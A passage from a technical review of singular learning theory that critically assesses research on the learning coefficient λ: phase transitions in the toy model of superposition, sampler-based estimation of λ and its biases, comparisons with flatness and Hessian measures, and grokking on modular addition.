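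The theorem on width contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't establish how wide the factors must be. It also keeps the permitted training error fixed as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues note that this leaves open whether guessing could work at each width under a stricter limit on the error.

### The polygon network under both kinds of learning

The polygon network, known as the toy model of superposition, allows a closer comparison. It computes

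f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W has two rows and six columns and b contains six biases, for 18 parameters in all. Each input has one active feature with a strength between 0 and 1, and the network tries to reproduce it. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, and the arrows of a good solution point to the corners of a regular polygon.

For the hexagon, the only direction that leaves the loss unchanged is a rotation of the whole figure, so the other 17 directions are constrained and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth feature has a negative bias and a very short arrow or none, so its output is always zero. Small changes to the arrow's two coordinates and the bias have no effect, which leaves 14 constrained directions and λ = 7. A variant of the pentagon gives the sixth feature a small positive bias, so the network always outputs a small positive value for it. This constrains the three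 free parameters and raises λ to 8.5.

Counting directions gives λ for these solutions but not for squares, where the loss isn't analytic, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ for squares by sampling.

| Solution | λ | Loss | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon variant | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The last column is half the squared length of the parameter vector, because the bell-curve prior makes large weights less probable. The posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon when the hexagon's lower loss outweighs its other costs:

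0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The equation predicts a switch at n = 601, which sampling confirmed. Without the constant, it predicts 445. The prediction therefore depended on the constant as well as on λ, and Chen and colleagues assumed that most of the constant came from the prior. Their formulas are also inconsistent, because the printed probability model uses half the squared error while the losses in the table use all of it. Halving the losses would move the predicted switch to about 1,300, so the prediction agrees with the sampling only if the sampler used the full error.

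A second test used five features. The formula correctly predicted that dominance would switch from the square to the pentagon and that a variant of the square would never dominate, even though the variant has a lower loss than the ordinary square.

Chen and colleagues then trained the six-feature network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started some runs near a square, so that training would pass through solutions with high loss, and started 400 others at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss stayed level at the values of known polygons and then dropped, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. They propose that every such transition has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning that the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size n. Their calculations supported this for most of the observed transitions but were inconclusive for two between variants of the square,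 because the predicted switch came at a very small n.

The researchers never saw SGD make the main Bayesian transition, between the pentagon and the hexagon, although the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples. They suggest that the two may be far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss. Even with the program they used to sample the posterior, most runs at 4,000 examples rarely left the region they started in.

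SGD moved from the ordinary pentagon to the variant. According to the table, the posterior makes this switch at about 1,600 examples. At 1,000, the ordinary pentagon is still about 30 times as probable as the variant, and sampling also found it more often. SGD therefore moved to the solution with the lower posterior probability for the same data. This doesn't refute the proposal about antecedents, which requires only that the posterior switch at some sample size, but it shows that the proposal is a weak guide to what SGD will do with a given dataset.

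Theories of learning in stages can also explain the rising estimates of λ, so the estimates don't favor SLT over those theories. In this network, solutions with lower loss usually constrain more parameters, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs of similar stages in linear networks.

### Whether free energy predicts waiting times

If ridges can prevent a transition, they should also affect how long it takes. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether a similar relationship holds for networks, with free energy in place of chemical energy.

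The main test used grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. Only 168 grokked. For these, Lakkapragada compared the logarithm of the delay before generalization with the change in estimated free energy between the memorizing network and the generalizing one. The two were weakly correlated in the direction Lakkapragada expected.

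The experiment measured the difference between the two end states, which doesn't determine the height of the barrier between them. Two valleys whose floors differ by 5 units could have a ridge of 6 units between them or one of 60. Lakkapragada leaves measuring the barrier to future work. The analysis also discarded the 332 networks that never grokked, which probably removed the longest waits. The signs in the printed definitions contradict each other, so it is unclear whether the hypothesis links a larger fall in free energy to a longer wait or a shorter one.

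A second test used 60 networks like the polygon network. The relationship sloped upward with one method of detecting transitions and downward with a simpler one, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. Neither experiment shows whether free energy barriers determine how fast networks learn.

### Motion along a set of perfect solutions

Some transitions don't require crossing a ridge. Large networks often have connected sets of parameter settings that all fit the training data perfectly, and noise can move the network around within such a set. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks where it goes. The analysis uses the equation

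dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dW

where V is the loss on a fixed dataset, ∇V is its gradient, and dW is random noise of equal strength in every direction. A large β corresponds to a small learning rate.

The main example is the loss V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂). With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, it becomes x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both coordinate axes. Away from the origin, the loss rises as x₂² near the x₁-axis, so λ is 1/2 there, and as x₁⁴ near the x₂-axis, where λ is 1/4.

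Suppose the network starts on the x₁-axis. Noise pushes x₂ away from zero and the loss pushes it back, so x₂ fluctuates rapidly while x₁ changes slowly. These fluctuations keep the average of βV at 1/2, whatever the value of x₁. The force on x₁ is −4βV/x₁, which averages to

−2/x₁

This pulls the network toward the origin with a strength of 2 at x₁ = 1 and 20 at x₁ = 0.1. Despite the noise, the network soon reaches the origin, with an expected time of 1/2 when it starts from x₁ = 1. Under Larsson's scaling, that is about 5,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 at 0.001.

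When the network reaches the origin, it moves onto the x₂-axis and stays on it, so local motion alone has taken it from λ = 1/2 to λ = 1/4. The average pull toward the origin is now only 1/(2x₂), so noise can carry the network back and forth along this axis.

Larsson's general theorem covers any nonnegative analytic loss. It groups the perfect solutions by λ and m and gives a candidate for how the network moves within each group. The results suggest that a network moves from one group to another only if the new group is more singular, which usually means a smaller λ, and that it ends in the most singular group it can reach without leaving the set of perfect solutions. Weight decay adds a pull toward smaller weights but doesn't change the rest of the result.

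This partly answers the objection that local search can miss the solutions the posterior favors, because local search and the posterior can agree when the solutions are connected. It doesn't answer the objection for the pentagon and the hexagon, which have different losses.

A move to a smaller λ also need not improve generalization. In Larsson's example, a network computes a²bx with a target of zero, so its loss is proportional to a⁴b². Every point on either axis computes the same function, so the move changes λ but not the predictions. It can help only if the perfect solutions make different predictions on new data and the more singular ones predict better.

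Larsson has not shown that the actual process converges to the proposed motion as β grows, or that the motions within the separate groups join into a single process. The theorem requires an analytic loss, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks in general. The theorem's λ comes from the training loss on a fixed dataset, while Watanabe's comes from the average loss over the data source, and nobody has rigorously connected the two.

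### Flatness and the shape of the noise

Larsson builds on work by Li and colleagues (2022), who studied the case where the perfect solutions form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in every direction away from it. They proved that, with small steps, SGD's motion along the surface converges to a specific random process that drifts toward flatter solutions. In their setting, λ is the same everywhere on the surface, so it can't explain the drift.

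On the x₁-axis of Larsson's example, the pull toward the smaller λ is the same as the pull toward flatter solutions until the network reaches the origin, so observing it would not favor SLT. If the curvature across the valley is h(x₁), noise of equal strength in every direction produces an average pull of −h′/(2h). Here h = 2x₁⁴, which gives −2/x₁ again.

SLT and a theory based only on the Hessian make different predictions on the other axis. Every second derivative of the loss is zero there, so curvature does not favor one point over another. Larsson's calculation still gives a pull of 1/(2x₂) toward the origin, because the valley widens in that direction in a way that second derivatives don't capture. Such a drift in a real network would be evidence for the geometry that SLT describes over the Hessian-only theory.

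All of this depends on the noise, and SGD's noise is different. If a network fits every example with zero loss, each example's gradient is zero, so random batches produce no noise. Noise must then come from another source, such as random errors added to the labels. Larsson identifies noise whose covariance equals the Hessian as an important case that the proof doesn't cover.

The averaging argument gives a rough idea of what would change in that case. On the x₁-axis, the noise would act only across the valley, and the average pull would be −4x₁³ instead of −2/x₁. Starting from x₁ = 1, the network would reach 0.1 at time 12 or so, but it would never reach the origin. On the x₂-axis, the noise would vanish and the network would stop moving.

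An experimenter could therefore start several copies of a network from the same perfect solution and vary only the shape of the noise, not its overall strength. Larsson's result predicts that noise of equal strength in every direction will move the network to connected solutions with a smaller λ. If noise shaped like the Hessian had the same effect, the mechanism might extend to more realistic training. If the effect disappeared, the posterior would predict the results of such training poorly, because Watanabe's formulas don't include the shape of an optimizer's noise.

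## Measuring the learning coefficient and separating it from flatness

Exact values of λ are rarely available for real networks, so to test predictions about it, researchers usually estimate it by perturbing a trained network's weights and recording how much the loss rises. Flatness measures work in much the same way, so an estimate of λ can support SLT over the theory of flat minima only where the two kinds of measure disagree.

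### The estimator

Lau and colleagues set out the method in *The Local Learning Coefficient*:

1. Choose a trained network, with parameters w*.
2. Starting from w*, run Langevin dynamics on random batches of data, and add a force that pulls the parameters back toward w*.
3. Discard the early samples and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ.

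In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

where L is the loss on the data. E is an average over parameter settings w, which the sampler should visit with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2)

The number γ sets the strength of the pull, and the inverse temperature β is usually 1/log n.

We can check the formula by hand on w² and w⁴. If w has a probability density proportional to exp(−g(w)), integration by parts shows that the average of w·g′(w) is 1. Without the pull, the loss w² gives g(w) = nβw² and w·g′(w) = 2nβw², so nβw² averages 1/2, which is λ. For w⁴, w·g′(w) is 4nβw⁴, so nβw⁴ averages 1/4, which is also the correct λ.

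β is chosen so that n times the average loss estimates the free energy. At inverse temperature β, n times the average loss exceeds nL(w*) by about λ/β. The free energy exceeds nL(w*) by λ log n, so the two agree if β = 1/log n. With a million examples, β is about 0.07, so samples spread farther from w* than they would under the ordinary posterior. Watanabe had used this temperature to estimate the free energy of a whole model. Lau and colleagues keep the sampler near one solution, and they conjecture that a suitable soft pull toward that solution gives the same coefficient as a hard boundary around it.

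Even a perfect sampler gives the exact λ only in the limit of infinite data. For (ab)² on the square from −1 to 1, the estimate at the crossing is about 1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 2), which is 0.42 for a million examples, compared with a true value of 1/2. The shortfall comes from the multiplicity, which is 2 here. A shortfall of this size matters little in a network whose λ is in the hundreds.

### How the settings change the estimate

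Suppose the loss near w* is an ordinary bowl with curvature h in each direction. With the pull included, a perfect sampler returns

λ̂ = ½ Σ h/(h + γ/(nβ))

This is exactly half the effective dimensionality, the flatness measure that Wilson prefers, with its constant α equal to γ/(nβ). Directions with curvature much smaller than γ/(nβ) add almost nothing to it.

That cutoff can be high enough that slightly curved directions add little to the estimate. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on 60,000 handwritten digits and estimated λ at around 1,000. They used γ = 100, which puts the cutoff at a curvature of about 0.018. If the loss were a bowl, a direction with curvature 0.001 would have added only 5% of its full 1/2 to the estimate. The low estimate therefore doesn't show that the other directions are exactly flat.

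A weak pull causes a different problem if w* isn't quite a minimum, because the sampler can move to settings with a lower loss. A slope of s in one direction lowers the estimate by (nβs)²/γ, provided the slope continues as far as the sampler goes. With a million examples, a slope of 0.0001 lowers it by 52 if γ = 1 and by 0.5 if γ = 100. The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for λ itself. The risk is greatest in the middle of training, when a network is rarely at a minimum.

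Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. Steep directions limit how large the steps can be, and flat directions then need many steps. Their experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and runs of 2,500 or 3,000 steps. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. In a bowl-shaped loss, these settings would have the following effects:

- A direction with curvature 1 would reach 94% of its final variance after 3,000 steps.
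- A direction with curvature 0.01 would reach only 3%, so its contribution would be far too small.
- A direction with curvature 1,000 would contribute about 30% too much, because the steps overshoot.
- Above a curvature of roughly 4,300, the sampler would diverge.

Some failures are visible in the loss, which should rise at first and then level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They also suggest calculating how often a standard correction for numerical error would accept the sampler's steps, and aiming for 90–95%. A much lower rate suggests that the steps are too large. When runs diverge or fall into regions of lower loss, they advise a γ between 1 and 10, smaller steps and longer runs. If the estimate keeps changing as the researcher varies γ or the length of the run, it mostly reflects those settings.

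Researchers often compare networks using estimates made with the same settings, as Lau and colleagues did for ResNet18, whose true λ is unknown. This is fairer than comparing estimates made with different settings, but the cutoff still affects the results. If one network's curvatures are all ten times smaller than another's, fewer of its directions have curvatures above the cutoff, so its estimated λ is lower even if the true values are equal.

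### Tests on networks with a known λ

Deep linear networks provide the best check on estimates of λ, because Aoyagi has derived their λ exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of these networks, with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values across this range, whether the sampler started at the parameters that had generated the data or at a solution found by SGD.

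However, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all perfect solutions, and the solution being tested may have a larger one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose own λ they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions of their network, and others were typically less degenerate. Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared five samplers, using a million examples and 50,000 steps per run.

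The plain sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but consistently underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps didn't help much, because more runs then broke down numerically. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, systematically overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both papers show the sizes of the errors in graphs and give no summary number.

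These biases matter for tests of SLT because the theory's most interesting predictions compare a more degenerate solution with a less degenerate one. Plain SGLD would exaggerate the difference between them, and the RMSProp variant could do so by raising the estimate for the less degenerate solution. An experiment that needs only the order of two values is safer, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the two adaptive samplers preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes in large networks. They could compare the two kinds of solution only on networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating λ at the less degenerate solutions quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow.

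They also estimated λ for single attention heads in a small language model, where the true value is unknown. The RMSProp variant gave consistent curves over training, unlike plain SGLD. When the steps were too large, the RMSProp variant failed outright, but plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate without warning.

No theorem guarantees that these samplers work. The standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution, and deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed it. Deep linear networks also cover only part of the theory, because their λ is always half the number of constrained directions on some nearby sheet of solutions. A loss like w⁴, with λ = 1/4, never arises in them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* provides a partial check for three-layer networks with smooth activations, since an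 estimate well above its bound must be wrong.

### What λ adds to curvature

A common way to measure flatness is to add random noise of variance σ² to every weight and average the rise in loss. In a quadratic bowl, this average is σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all the curvatures. The estimator of λ also uses an average rise in loss, but its disturbances are smaller in steeper directions, so each direction that is steep enough adds the same 1/2 to the estimate. For curvatures of 100 and 1, the trace is 101 and λ is 1. If the first curvature doubles, the trace rises to 201 and λ stays at 1.

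The rank of the Hessian, which is the number of curved directions, is a closer rival. To prove that λ is at least half this number, Muta and Imaizumi choose coordinates in which the excess loss near the minimum splits into two parts:

u₁² + … + u_r² + R(v)

Here r is the rank, and R depends only on the remaining coordinates v and has no curvature at the minimum. Because R is never negative, adding it cannot lower the loss or enlarge the volume within a given tolerance, so λ is at least r/2.

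The two parts share no coordinates, so their values of λ add, and λ is r/2 plus R's contribution. If R is zero everywhere near the minimum, the perfect solutions form a smooth surface, the loss grows quadratically away from it, and 2λ equals the rank. SLT then makes the same prediction as a theory that counts curved directions, so no experiment there can favor SLT. The hexagon in the polygon network is one such solution.

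| Loss | Minimum | Trace of the Hessian | Rank of the Hessian | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | (0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100a² + b² | (0, 0) | 202 | 2 | 2 |
| (ab − 1)² | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (ab − 1)² | (10, 0.1) | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| (ab)² | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (ab)² | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last three rows show that the Hessian's rank can misstate a solution's complexity. For (ab)², moving from (1, 0) to the crossing lowers the rank from 1 to 0 but leaves λ unchanged, so the rank understates the crossing's complexity. Muta and Imaizumi report a similar gap between 2λ and the rank at one solution of a matrix factorization problem.

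Such a gap is harder to find in a trained network. The curvatures usually shrink gradually toward zero, so there is no clear cutoff for counting them, and the true rank may include thousands of directions too flat to matter. Muta and Imaizumi compared estimates of 2λ with the curvatures of small networks that output zero. With the smooth activation function GELU, 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large curvatures. With ReLU, where the theorem doesn't apply because the loss isn't analytic, the results did not clearly support it.

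The formula for a bowl suggests that it is fairer to compare twice the estimated λ with the effective dimensionality, calculated with α = γ/(nβ), than with the rank. If it matches the effective dimensionality, the estimate provides no evidence of anything beyond curvature. If the two differ by more than the sampler's known errors, the loss isn't a simple bowl at the scale the sampler explores.

### A bound outside the Bayesian setting

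Muta and Imaizumi's limit on the number of representative settings, known as a covering-number bound, leads to a bound on test loss. For every setting w within a distance δ of a perfect solution, with high probability,

test loss ≤ training loss + 96 √(2λMB/n) + Cδ² + η

B is the largest possible loss on an example in that neighborhood, M limits how fast the loss changes along the curved directions, and C is a constant. The small margin η determines the probability that the bound holds.

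The bound applies regardless of how the network reached w, so λ limits test loss for a network trained by SGD as well as for a Bayesian learner. But w must already be close to a parameter setting that reproduces the truth exactly, and the theorem provides no way to check this. The term Cδ² also doesn't shrink with more data.

The bound is also numerically weak. With λ = 1,000, a million examples and M = B = 1, the term containing λ is about 4.3, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The term drops below 1 only with more than 18 million examples. It shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than the λ/n term in Watanabe's law.

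The proof also gives no reason to prefer λ to the Hessian's rank r, which counts the curved directions. Muta and Imaizumi first derive the covering bound with r as the exponent, then replace r with 2λ. Since 2λ is at least as large as r, the bound with r is at least as tight. The theorem does justify using λ as a measure of complexity outside Bayesian learning.

### Rescaling the layers

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its curvatures, but not its function or λ. For the loss (ab − 1)² in the table, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the trace of the Hessian from 4 to 200. λ stays the same because it is the exponent in how volume scales near the minimum, and a smooth, reversible change of coordinates only multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor. The rank of the Hessian doesn't change either, so rescaling is an argument against measures of how steep the directions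 are, but not against counts of the steep directions.

The estimator only partly has this property. Its noise and its pull are equally strong in every direction, so rescaling a layer changes which directions it explores. Lau and colleagues rescaled the layers of small ReLU networks across eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimate throughout, but only after adjusting the sampler by hand to undo the rescaling. Without the adjustment, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps. A researcher who doesn't know how a network's layers are scaled would have to infer the adjustment from how the sampler moves.

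*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) modifies existing flatness measures so that they don't change under reparameterization. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) presents a measure that doesn't change under linear reparameterizations and tracks generalization better than several earlier measures. Zhang, Reid and colleagues caution in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) that measures corrected for the scale of whole layers can still change when single neurons are rescaled. λ is guaranteed to be invariant under a wider range of reparameterizations, but a test of SLT against flatness should use one of the corrected flatness measures.

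Zhang and colleagues also found that a rescaled network soon returns to a typical flatness if training continues. The constructed examples may therefore be poor evidence about the solutions SGD reaches by itself. A more practical problem was that flatness tracked test error much less well when they trained with some popular variants of SGD, including Adam.

The logarithm of P(f), the probability that random parameters give the learned function, has been proposed as a better predictor of generalization than flatness. It doesn't change when the parameters are rescaled in a way that preserves the function, and on image classification it tracked test error even where flatness did not. P(f) is the central quantity of the parameter-function account, so solving the rescaling problem gives SLT no advantage over that rival.

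### Test error and compression

Lau and colleagues compared the estimated λ with test accuracy in ResNet18 networks. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much of each step carries over to the next) one at a time, with five random starts per setting. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower estimate and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached zero training loss, so the estimate distinguished networks that the training loss could not.

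The theory of flat minima already predicts this result for learning rate and batch size, and by the formula for a bowl, flatter solutions give lower estimates even when λ is the same. Lau and colleagues also tested Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to seek wide valleys. As they expected, it reached solutions with lower estimates than ordinary SGD did. But Zhang and colleagues found a weaker link between flatness and test error for some optimizers, including Entropy-SGD, so a lower estimate under Entropy-SGD need not mean better generalization.

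Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied compression instead of test error. They begin with a theorem about sending data in two parts, first a description of a model and then the data encoded with that model. With n examples, the sender needs to describe the parameters only precisely enough to keep excess loss below about 1/n, so the length of the description depends on the volume of parameter settings that meet that bound. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, there is a code whose total length exceeds the ideal by the complexity terms of the free energy formula, the largest of which is λ log n. With λ = 1,000 and a million examples, that term is about 20,000 bits. For a regular model with 1.9 million parameters, it would be about 19 million bits.

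Urdshals and colleagues took language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compressed each one at many points in training until its loss had risen by a set amount. One method was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Models with a larger estimated λ were generally harder to compress, and for quantization the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the researchers treat this agreement as an independent check on the estimates.

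The check is only partly independent of the λ estimates, because both methods disturb the weights and measure the rise in loss. A theory based on curvature also predicts a relationship between curvature and compressibility. If rounding moves each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s, a bowl-shaped loss rises on average by s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. One more bit per weight halves s and divides the rise by four, so a network with four times the trace needs one extra bit per weight to keep the rise the same. The agreement in Pythia is good evidence that the estimates track something real about these models at a scale where calibration is impossible, but it doesn't show that λ explains compressibility better than curvature does. Showing that requires a network in which λ and the trace of the Hessian change differently, as they do during grokking on modular addition.

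## A test case: delayed generalization on modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock. With a modulus of 53, the numbers run from 0 to 52 and then start again, so 30 + 40 = 17. There are 53² = 2,809 pairs to add. Researchers typically train a small network on about 40% of the pairs and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the others. After many more passes through the same data, its accuracy on the other pairs rises abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking, and Lakkapragada studied it on the same task.

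Modular addition is a suitable test for SLT because the network moves from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one while the training loss stays near zero. When the losses are equal, the free energy formula ranks the solutions by λ, apart from the constants, so SLT suggests that the generalizing solution has the smaller λ. SLT doesn't predict when the network will switch, because n is fixed during training. The smaller λ is a distinctive prediction only if we couldn't also get it by counting parameters, measuring curvature or following the gradient.

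### A formula close to the parameter count

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived a formula for λ in a two-layer network that computes

f(x) = V(Wᵀx)²

The input x has p entries for each of the two numbers, with a 1 in the position of the number and zeros elsewhere. Each of the K hidden neurons squares its input, and the network has one output for each of the p possible answers. A neuron therefore has 2p input weights and p output weights. If you double its input weights and divide its output weights by four, the function stays the same, so one of its 3p directions has no effect. If all the other directions matter,

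λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896. Half the parameter count is 81,408, so counting parameters, without using SLT, gets within 1% of the formula. The difference of 512, or K/2, comes entirely from the scaling symmetries, which can't favor one working solution over another.

The derivation assumes that the solution is generic, meaning that no special relationship between the neurons lets the weights change in further directions without changing the loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may violate this assumption and have a smaller λ. Trained networks probably do violate it, because those that generalize on this task have very regular weights.

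The generic value is also the largest possible λ for any solution in which every neuron is active, including one that memorizes. If the final network had λ = 80,896, then λ could not have fallen during grokking. The paper's formula for memorization gives at most pK/2 = 27,136, less than the value for generalization, but it treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. The two formulas therefore don't establish that λ falls.

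The formula also treats every coefficient of the network's quadratic function as if it affected the loss, but this task has only 2,809 inputs. Each has 53 outputs, so the loss depends on 148,877 numbers. Except at singular points, λ can be at most half of that, about 74,400, so the formula's value is already too high.

The same network can also solve the task with only 208 of its 1,024 neurons. We can write the correct answers as a sum of 26 waves, and eight squaring neurons are enough to produce each wave exactly. If the other 816 neurons have output weights of zero, each adds at most 53/2 to λ, so λ for the whole network is at most about 38,100. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would prefer this solution to one with λ = 80,896. The formula therefore doesn't describe the solution that the posterior should favor under SLT.

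### Growth with the width of the network

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with different values of p and K and estimated λ at the end of training. The estimates grew linearly with both, as the formula predicts. But the parameter count, 3pK, also grows linearly with both, so this result can't favor SLT over parameter counting.

The size of the estimates doesn't resolve the question either, because the estimate for the same network varied by orders of magnitude when the researchers changed only the sampler's step size and the strength of its pull toward the trained solution. They therefore kept these settings fixed and tested the formula's shape, treating the absolute values as meaningful only up to an unknown scale. This kind of experiment can't distinguish 80,896 from 81,408, or even from 38,100.

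The training data also limit what the sampler can measure. At p = 53, the training set has about 1,124 pairs, which fix about 59,600 output values. If a network fits these values exactly, λ calculated from the training loss is at most about 29,800, except at singular points. The sampler used only training data, so even a perfectly accurate sampler wouldn't normally return the formula's value.

The growth of λ with width is also awkward for SLT's explanation of generalization. If λ/n sets the excess loss, doubling the width should double that loss, yet Cullen and colleagues report that networks of every width they tried eventually generalized. Both could be true, because a wider network could have a higher loss and still give the right answers. But the λ/n law can't apply at this sample size. With λ = 80,896 and 1,124 examples, λ/n is about 72, while a network that always outputs zero has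 an excess loss of only 0.5 if the noise has variance 1.

According to Cullen and colleagues, the growth shows that a wide network isn't just a small solution with spare neurons. That seems right if the estimates are reliable. The growth also suggests that training doesn't find the solution with the smallest λ, since the wider networks could have used the small solution too.

### What happens to λ during grokking

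The main experiment followed networks with p = 53 and K = 1,024 through training, with 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy (accuracy on the held-out pairs) stayed low for a long time. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy increased sharply, even though the sampler did not use the validation pairs.

Parameter counting can't explain the fall, since the number of parameters never changes. The fall is consistent with SLT if the network was moving to a more degenerate solution. But nobody derived the size or timing of the fall, and Cullen and colleagues say that the movement between solutions depends on the optimizer. Estimates made before the end of training are also less reliable, because the network may not be at a minimum.

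Cullen and colleagues also measured the trace of the Hessian, which behaved much like the estimated λ until the end of grokking. Both peaked before the network generalized and then fell. The two diverged only after training and validation accuracy had leveled off, when λ fell further to a plateau and the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network's internal representation while making the remaining important directions steeper.

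So λ and the trace measure different things. But they diverged too late to show which tracks generalization better. A theory that uses all the curvatures, not only their sum, can also account for the divergence. Suppose a bowl-shaped loss has four directions with curvature 1, and these change to one with curvature 10 and three with 0.01. The trace rises from 4 to about 10. With the sampler settings from this experiment, the estimated λ falls from 1.7 to 0.6, although the true λ is 2 throughout. Comparing λ with the effective dimensionality would have been a fairer test than comparing it with the trace.

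They also varied the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over the whole run, and included only networks that eventually generalized. Higher learning rates made grokking less severe and lowered the peak in the estimated λ. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as large steps steering the network away from solutions with a high λ. The theory of flat minima would explain the result equally well, and larger steps may also just move the network along the same path faster.

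### An earlier comparison with memorization

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, had made a more informative comparison during a weekend hackathon. They trained some networks on modular addition and others on a random table of answers, which a network can only memorize. The table was symmetric, so a + b and b + a still had the same answer.

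The estimated λ grew linearly with p for networks that learned addition and roughly as p² for networks that memorized. Between p = 5 and p = 25, the estimate for memorizing networks matched the number of memorized facts almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. The parameter count grows only linearly with p in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The estimates rose only slightly when the researchers made the network more than three times as large.

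This is better evidence for λ than the growth Cullen and colleagues found, because it separates λ from the parameter count. It also conflicts with their result on width, where the estimates rose in proportion to K. The networks and sampler settings differed, and either difference could explain the conflict. Until somebody runs both architectures with the same sampler settings, we can't treat growth with width as a general fact about λ on this task.

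Other theories can also explain why memorization is more complex. A list of random answers gets longer with every entry, while a rule for addition stays short, so a theory based on compression predicts that complexity grows faster for memorization. Each memorized answer also constrains the weights, which would add to a count of curved directions. Panickssery and Vaintrob argue against such a count because it would give either zero or a number that grows with the number of circuits. Networks with the largest modulus learned between four and seven separate circuits for addition, yet the estimates for them stayed within about 10% of each other.

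The actual values matched the theory less closely, with the estimates for addition about twice the value predicted for a single circuit. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggested afterward that the relevant solutions run at least two circuits. This would explain the factor of two, but it was fitted to the result rather than predicted. The values of p for the two kinds of network also barely overlapped in the range where the memorizing networks trained well.

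They also estimated λ during training and found that it followed the validation loss. To get this result, they adjusted the sampler's temperature and stopped it from moving along the gradient. One reader objected that the estimate was rising faster when the network began to generalize, and that the falling training loss could explain this. In the later experiment by Cullen and colleagues, the estimate instead fell during generalization, after training accuracy had leveled off.

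### The mean-field account

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, also study a Bayesian learner. They assume Langevin dynamics with weight decay, run for long enough to sample from the posterior. But where SLT fixes the network and lets the data grow, they let the modulus and the width grow together. Their calculation for modular addition goes roughly as follows:

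1. In a very wide network with small output weights, the input weights of each hidden neuron become an independent draw from one shared distribution.
2. Weight decay makes large weights less probable. Weights that help to reduce the network's remaining error become more probable.
3. The remaining error depends on the average over all the neurons, so one has to solve for the error and the distribution together.
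4. The symmetries of modular addition simplify this problem. The remaining error is always the target multiplied by a single number a, and each wave frequency can have its own equation.

Let r be the strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights, assuming that it is equally strong for both input numbers. Minus the logarithm of the probability of r is then, up to a constant, p times

r − ua²r² + cr³/3

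The first term comes from weight decay and the second from the benefit of reducing the error. The third is an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose partly to keep the frequencies separate. The number u measures how strongly the data act on a neuron:

u = 2s²p²/(Kσ⁴)

Here s² controls the size of the output weights, and σ² is the noise variance. Lowering the noise has much the same effect as adding data.

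When u is small, the expression is lowest at r = 0, so neurons carry only random fluctuations. As u rises, a second minimum appears at a large value of r, which represents a neuron tuned to that frequency. The two minima are equally deep when ua² = √(4c/3). With p = 401, K = 1,000 and the other settings in the paper, and with none of the target learned yet (a² = 1), this happens at σ² ≈ 0.236. In the researchers' fuller numerical solution, the transition starts at about 0.227.

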